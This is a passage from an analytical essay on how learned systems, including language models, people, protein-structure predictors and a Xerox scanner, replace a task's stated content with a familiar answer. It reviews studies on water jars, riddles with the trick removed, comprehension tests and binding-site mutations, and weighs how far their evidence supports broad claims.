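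So the reply refutes the idea that overrides are unavoidable, but it does not show that they will disappear as models grow. McCoy and colleagues argue only that some tasks are harder for language models than others, not that models are incapable of them or that overrides are unavoidable.

### Water jars and coloured words

People also stick with familiar methods, which is called the Einstellung effect. The psychologist Abraham Luchins showed it with water-measuring problems that later researchers have adapted many times. In the version used in *Mind the Trap* (Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran, 2012), people get three jars, A, B and C, and a target amount, with instructions to use the simplest and shortest solution.

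In one of the first problems, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill B, pour out enough to fill A once, then enough to fill C twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

After several problems that this method solves, jars A, B and C hold 15, 39 and 3 units, and the target is 18. The method still works (39 − 15 − 3 − 3 = 18), but adding A and C is shorter (15 + 3 = 18). A person who uses the long method gets the right amount but breaks the instruction to find the shortest solution.

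The long method cannot solve a last kind of problem. With jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a target of 6, it gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9, while the short solution, 14 − 8, gives 6. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* reports that, in Luchins's work, people who had practised the long method took longer to solve such problems or failed to solve them at all.

Greenberg and colleagues used a similar design with word mazes. People received a point each time they used the long route where a shorter one existed, and each time they took more than a minute when only the short route worked. The 64 students with valid scores averaged about 3.1 out of 6 points before any of them received the mindfulness training that the study was testing.

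The Stroop effect shows how an existing habit can interfere with a task. If the word "red" appears in blue ink and the task is to name the ink colour, the correct answer is "blue". Reading is so automatic that people cannot avoid reading the word, which makes them slower to name the colour, though adults usually still get it right.

This resembles a result for o1-preview, which joined the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but used far more tokens on the second letters. In both cases, the unusual task took more work even though accuracy hardly changed, so a test that records only accuracy would miss the difference.

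In *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023) adapted psychological experiments for GPT-3, an older model, and found some human effects but not others. GPT-3 showed a related effect, size congruity, which in people means that comparing two numbers is harder when the smaller number appears in larger print. It did not show anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move toward a number mentioned beforehand.

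### Tests for the same habit in language models

In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the water-jar effect, also called a mental set, in GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. They used sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where a solver can ignore the two sevens and add 5 and 9. Other sums, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, have no such shortcut. The models attempted six sums of each kind, with or without examples of the other kind first.

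If the longer sums had created a mental set, the models should have done worse afterwards on the sums with a shortcut. In six comparisons, the score rose in four, stayed the same in one and fell by a single question in the other. The number of steps in the correct solutions did not change. Haq and colleagues nevertheless concluded that a mental set was present, because the models needed several written steps to do well on sums that people solve in one. But instructing a model to reason step by step makes it write more steps, so the number of steps is not evidence that the earlier sums formed a habit.

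The published answers also contain mistakes. For example, the published answer to 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6 is 15, but the correct number is 16. Two of the six answers to the shortcut sums are wrong, and so is one of the six answers to the longer sums. A model that solved every sum correctly would therefore score only four out of six on the shortcut sums and five out of six on the longer ones. Those were GPT-4o's best scores, so it may have made no errors.

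Even with correct answers, accuracy on these sums could not reveal a mental set, because both methods give the same number. A better test would include problems like the last water-jar example, where the practised method gives a wrong answer. The planted replies of "EU" are closer to such a test, since copying them always broke the instruction.

An earlier study, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues, 2023), used 618 puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*. Contestants must sort sixteen words into four groups, and some words suggest groups that are not part of the solution. One puzzle includes Churchill, Marx and Castro, which look like a set of historical figures. GPT-4 did much worse than the expert contestants, and adding more solved examples did not help. But the puzzles also require wordplay and knowledge of British culture,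 so a low overall score does not show how many errors the misleading words caused.

### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared people and recent models directly in *The Riddle Riddle*. They collected 30 riddles and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer would work.

In one riddle, a black dog stands in the road in a town painted black. The street lights have failed and a driver's headlights are broken. How could the driver see the dog? The answer is that it was daytime. In the literal version, it is night and all the street lights are working, so the driver could see the dog by their light, and someone who answers that it was daytime contradicts the question.

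Nine models answered every question ten times without extended reasoning, each time giving one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. One hundred adults also answered six questions each, on paper and with no time limit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' replies, and a person checked a sample of 240. The last column of the table shows how many of the original riddles each model could complete almost word for word after seeing the first 40% of each.

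| | Genuine riddles | Literal versions | Riddles recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
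| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The models did better on the riddles and people did better on the literal versions. The models treated the question as a trick in 90.8% of their errors on literal versions, and people took the question literally in 57.6% of their errors on genuine riddles.

The recall test links the errors to training. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the literal version, as the first two premises predict. But a model can know the familiar answer without giving it. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still answered 86% of the literal versions correctly.

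Fascendini and colleagues consider the objection that looking for a trick is reasonable, because questions that sound like riddles usually have one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether the content called for a trick. This reply is convincing for the dog, where the text rules out the familiar answer. It is weaker for a literal version of the egg riddle, which asks how one egg can be left after five people each take one from a basket of six. In the original, six people each take an egg, and the last one takes the basket with the egg still in it. Repeating that answer for the literal version adds a needless detail to a simple subtraction but contradicts nothing in the question.

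A few of the literal versions are odd questions. One asks what has keys and can open locks, and the expected answer is a locksmith or anyone with keys. The researchers therefore accepted some alternative answers, and the main results also held under stricter grading.

The human results do not show that people resist familiar answers better than models do. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, but these made up only 8 of the 600, so nearly everyone lacked the memorised answer that misled the models. A fairer comparison would be to teach people the riddles first and then give them the literal versions. The water-jar experiments are closer to that design, and people in them often keep using the method they have learned.

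### Whether people's scores are too high

Another study had found that people understood short statements better than language models did. Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) questioned its human scores in *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* and repeated the test with 120 people. In a typical item, participants read that Mary kissed Cleo and Alice, and are then asked whether anyone kissed Mary. The required answer is no.

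People got 85.2% right when they could see the statement and the question together, and 73.0% when the statement disappeared before the question appeared. Goldberg and colleagues argue that the second condition is closer to normal comprehension and that the original study overestimated people. GPT-4 scored 81%, and o1, a 2024 reasoning model, scored 100%.

Whether people should be allowed to reread the statement depends on what the comparison is for. A language model can draw on the whole prompt while it answers, so letting people reread seems the fairer match. Hiding the statement also tests their memory. The result shows that a "human score" depends heavily on the test conditions.

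The published version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better* (2026), also argues that the original study underestimated the models. Some of the supposed errors were sensible inferences, such as that someone probably kissed Mary back. Llama-2-70B gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one on every item.

These statements test who did what to whom, not whether a familiar answer replaces the specified one, so the paper does not overturn the riddle results. But the people in the riddle study also had unlimited time, and their 80.5% might have been lower under time pressure.

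People also get everyday questions wrong. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked 142 people and 46 language models to choose the more likely outcome in short scenes. People averaged 71% correct, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%.

In one scene, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. People were asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it is not on the stove, and 79% of people chose that answer. When stew replaced the coffee, fewer than 1% chose colder. People probably connect stew with a stove so strongly that they overlook where the stew is.

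Another explanation is that people expected the stove to matter because the question mentioned it, and assumed that Ali was about to heat the stew. When almost everyone gives the same "wrong" answer, there is some reason to doubt the scoring. Inattention cannot explain all the errors in the study, because in a second group of 70 people, those who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again when they saw it later.

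The same scenes were hard for many of the models. To find out why, Studdiford and Lupyan switched off attention heads in one model, Gemma 4 12B. Some heads responded mainly to incidental content, such as whether the object was a painting or a mountain, and others to the relation that determined the answer, such as north or south. Switching off the content heads made the model's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off heads at random.

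This is good evidence that incidental content causes the human-like errors in that model. It supports the same conclusion about people only by analogy, since similar errors can have different causes. The two most accurate models also resembled people less.

### Proteins with an altered binding site

Systems that do not process ordinary language, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold 3, provide another test of the argument. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many medicines work by attaching to a pocket in a protein, called the binding site. The small molecule that attaches is called a ligand. Programs like AlphaFold 3 take the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure and predict how the two fit together.

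Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed the binding site and checked whether the prediction changed with it. They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced all eleven amino acids that touch the ATP, in three ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what holds the ATP in place
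- with phenylalanine, a bulky one that should fill the pocket
- with amino acids whose size and chemical properties are very different from the originals

They gave the altered proteins to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. With glycine, all four kept the ATP in essentially its usual position. With phenylalanine, some predictions moved it, but two programs left it entirely inside the pocket. Some predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

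The researchers then used physics simulations to estimate how likely the ATP was to stay bound. The probability was 61% for the original protein, 42% with glycine and 0% with either of the other two changes. The usual position is therefore clearly wrong only with those two changes.

AlphaFold 3 showed the same tendency in a larger test on 285 protein-ligand pairs. Whichever change the researchers made, more than half of the ligands it had placed correctly stayed in the same position. But when the researchers altered glucose instead of the protein that binds it, Chai-1 moved the molecule out of the pocket after the first change.

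This is close to an override, because the altered sequence specifies a different protein and the program returns the familiar arrangement. The result also has a simpler cause, which has no direct counterpart in the π item. Most of these programs search databases for related proteins and use them as additional input. Masters and colleagues point out that changing a few amino acids probably leaves the search results the same. This is like a prompt that redefines π in one line and then attaches dozens of ordinary pages about π.

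Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, provide some support for this explanation. They replaced up to 70% of the amino acids in 200 proteins, choosing substitutes that should disrupt the structure. With 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same overall shape for single-chain proteins on average. The predictions of ESMFold, which does not use the related sequences, changed much more as the share replaced rose from 20% to 40%. The two programs also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

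A changed prediction is not necessarily correct either, because the researchers compared each prediction with the program's earlier one, not with a laboratory result. Their strongest evidence comes from 15 proteins that experiments have shown to switch shape after particular changes. AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original shape for these too.

### Scanners that swapped digits

A machine can replace what is on a page without having learned from a large collection of examples. In 2013 the computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox scanners were changing numbers in documents. A 6 on the paper could come out as a sharp, legible 8.

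The cause was a compression method that saves space by reusing similar shapes. The scanner divided the page into small patches, and when two looked similar enough, it stored one and used it in both places. If a small or blurred 6 resembled an 8 elsewhere on the page, the scanner could replace it with a copy of that 8.

The scanner shares the second premise with the other systems, because it treated two different things as the same when they looked alike. But it had no learned prior for 8 over 6. The wrong digit came from the same page, and a 6 could just as well have replaced an 8. The error resembles an override because the output is plausible and gives no sign of the mistake. It was also much simpler to fix, since engineers had written the matching rule and Xerox could remove it with a software update. Removing a language model's expectation that π begins with 3 would be harder, and users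 would not want that.

### Three claims about all such systems

The general argument can appear to support three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that every system that learns from examples *can* make this kind of error. The evidence is strong for closely tested systems, including language models, image models, protein predictors and people. It cannot prove the claim for every possible system, but doing well on one test is not a good reason to assume that a system is an exception. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 applied the implied condition every time in CORE-100, the matched pairs related to the car wash question, but got only about a third of the literal riddles right.

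The evidence contradicts the stronger claim that all such systems make these errors *often*. On the literal riddles, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 86% of the time under the same conditions in which Opus failed. Error rates also vary so much between tasks that no single figure could describe one model, let alone all of them.

Several results on particular tasks count against the strongest claim, that no such system can be cured, and nothing in the argument establishes it. Training on varied scales made a small vision model follow the stated scale almost fully. Training can also reduce rigidity in people. In a randomised experiment by Greenberg and colleagues, people who had taken a six-week mindfulness course stuck to the long water-jar method less than those on a waiting list.

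But these remedies worked only on tasks similar to those used in training or on a single kind of problem. No study covered here shows that a general-purpose model has stopped making overrides on unfamiliar tasks, and no finite set of tests could prove it. When an override would have serious consequences, it is safer to have a conventional program check the answer against the specification.
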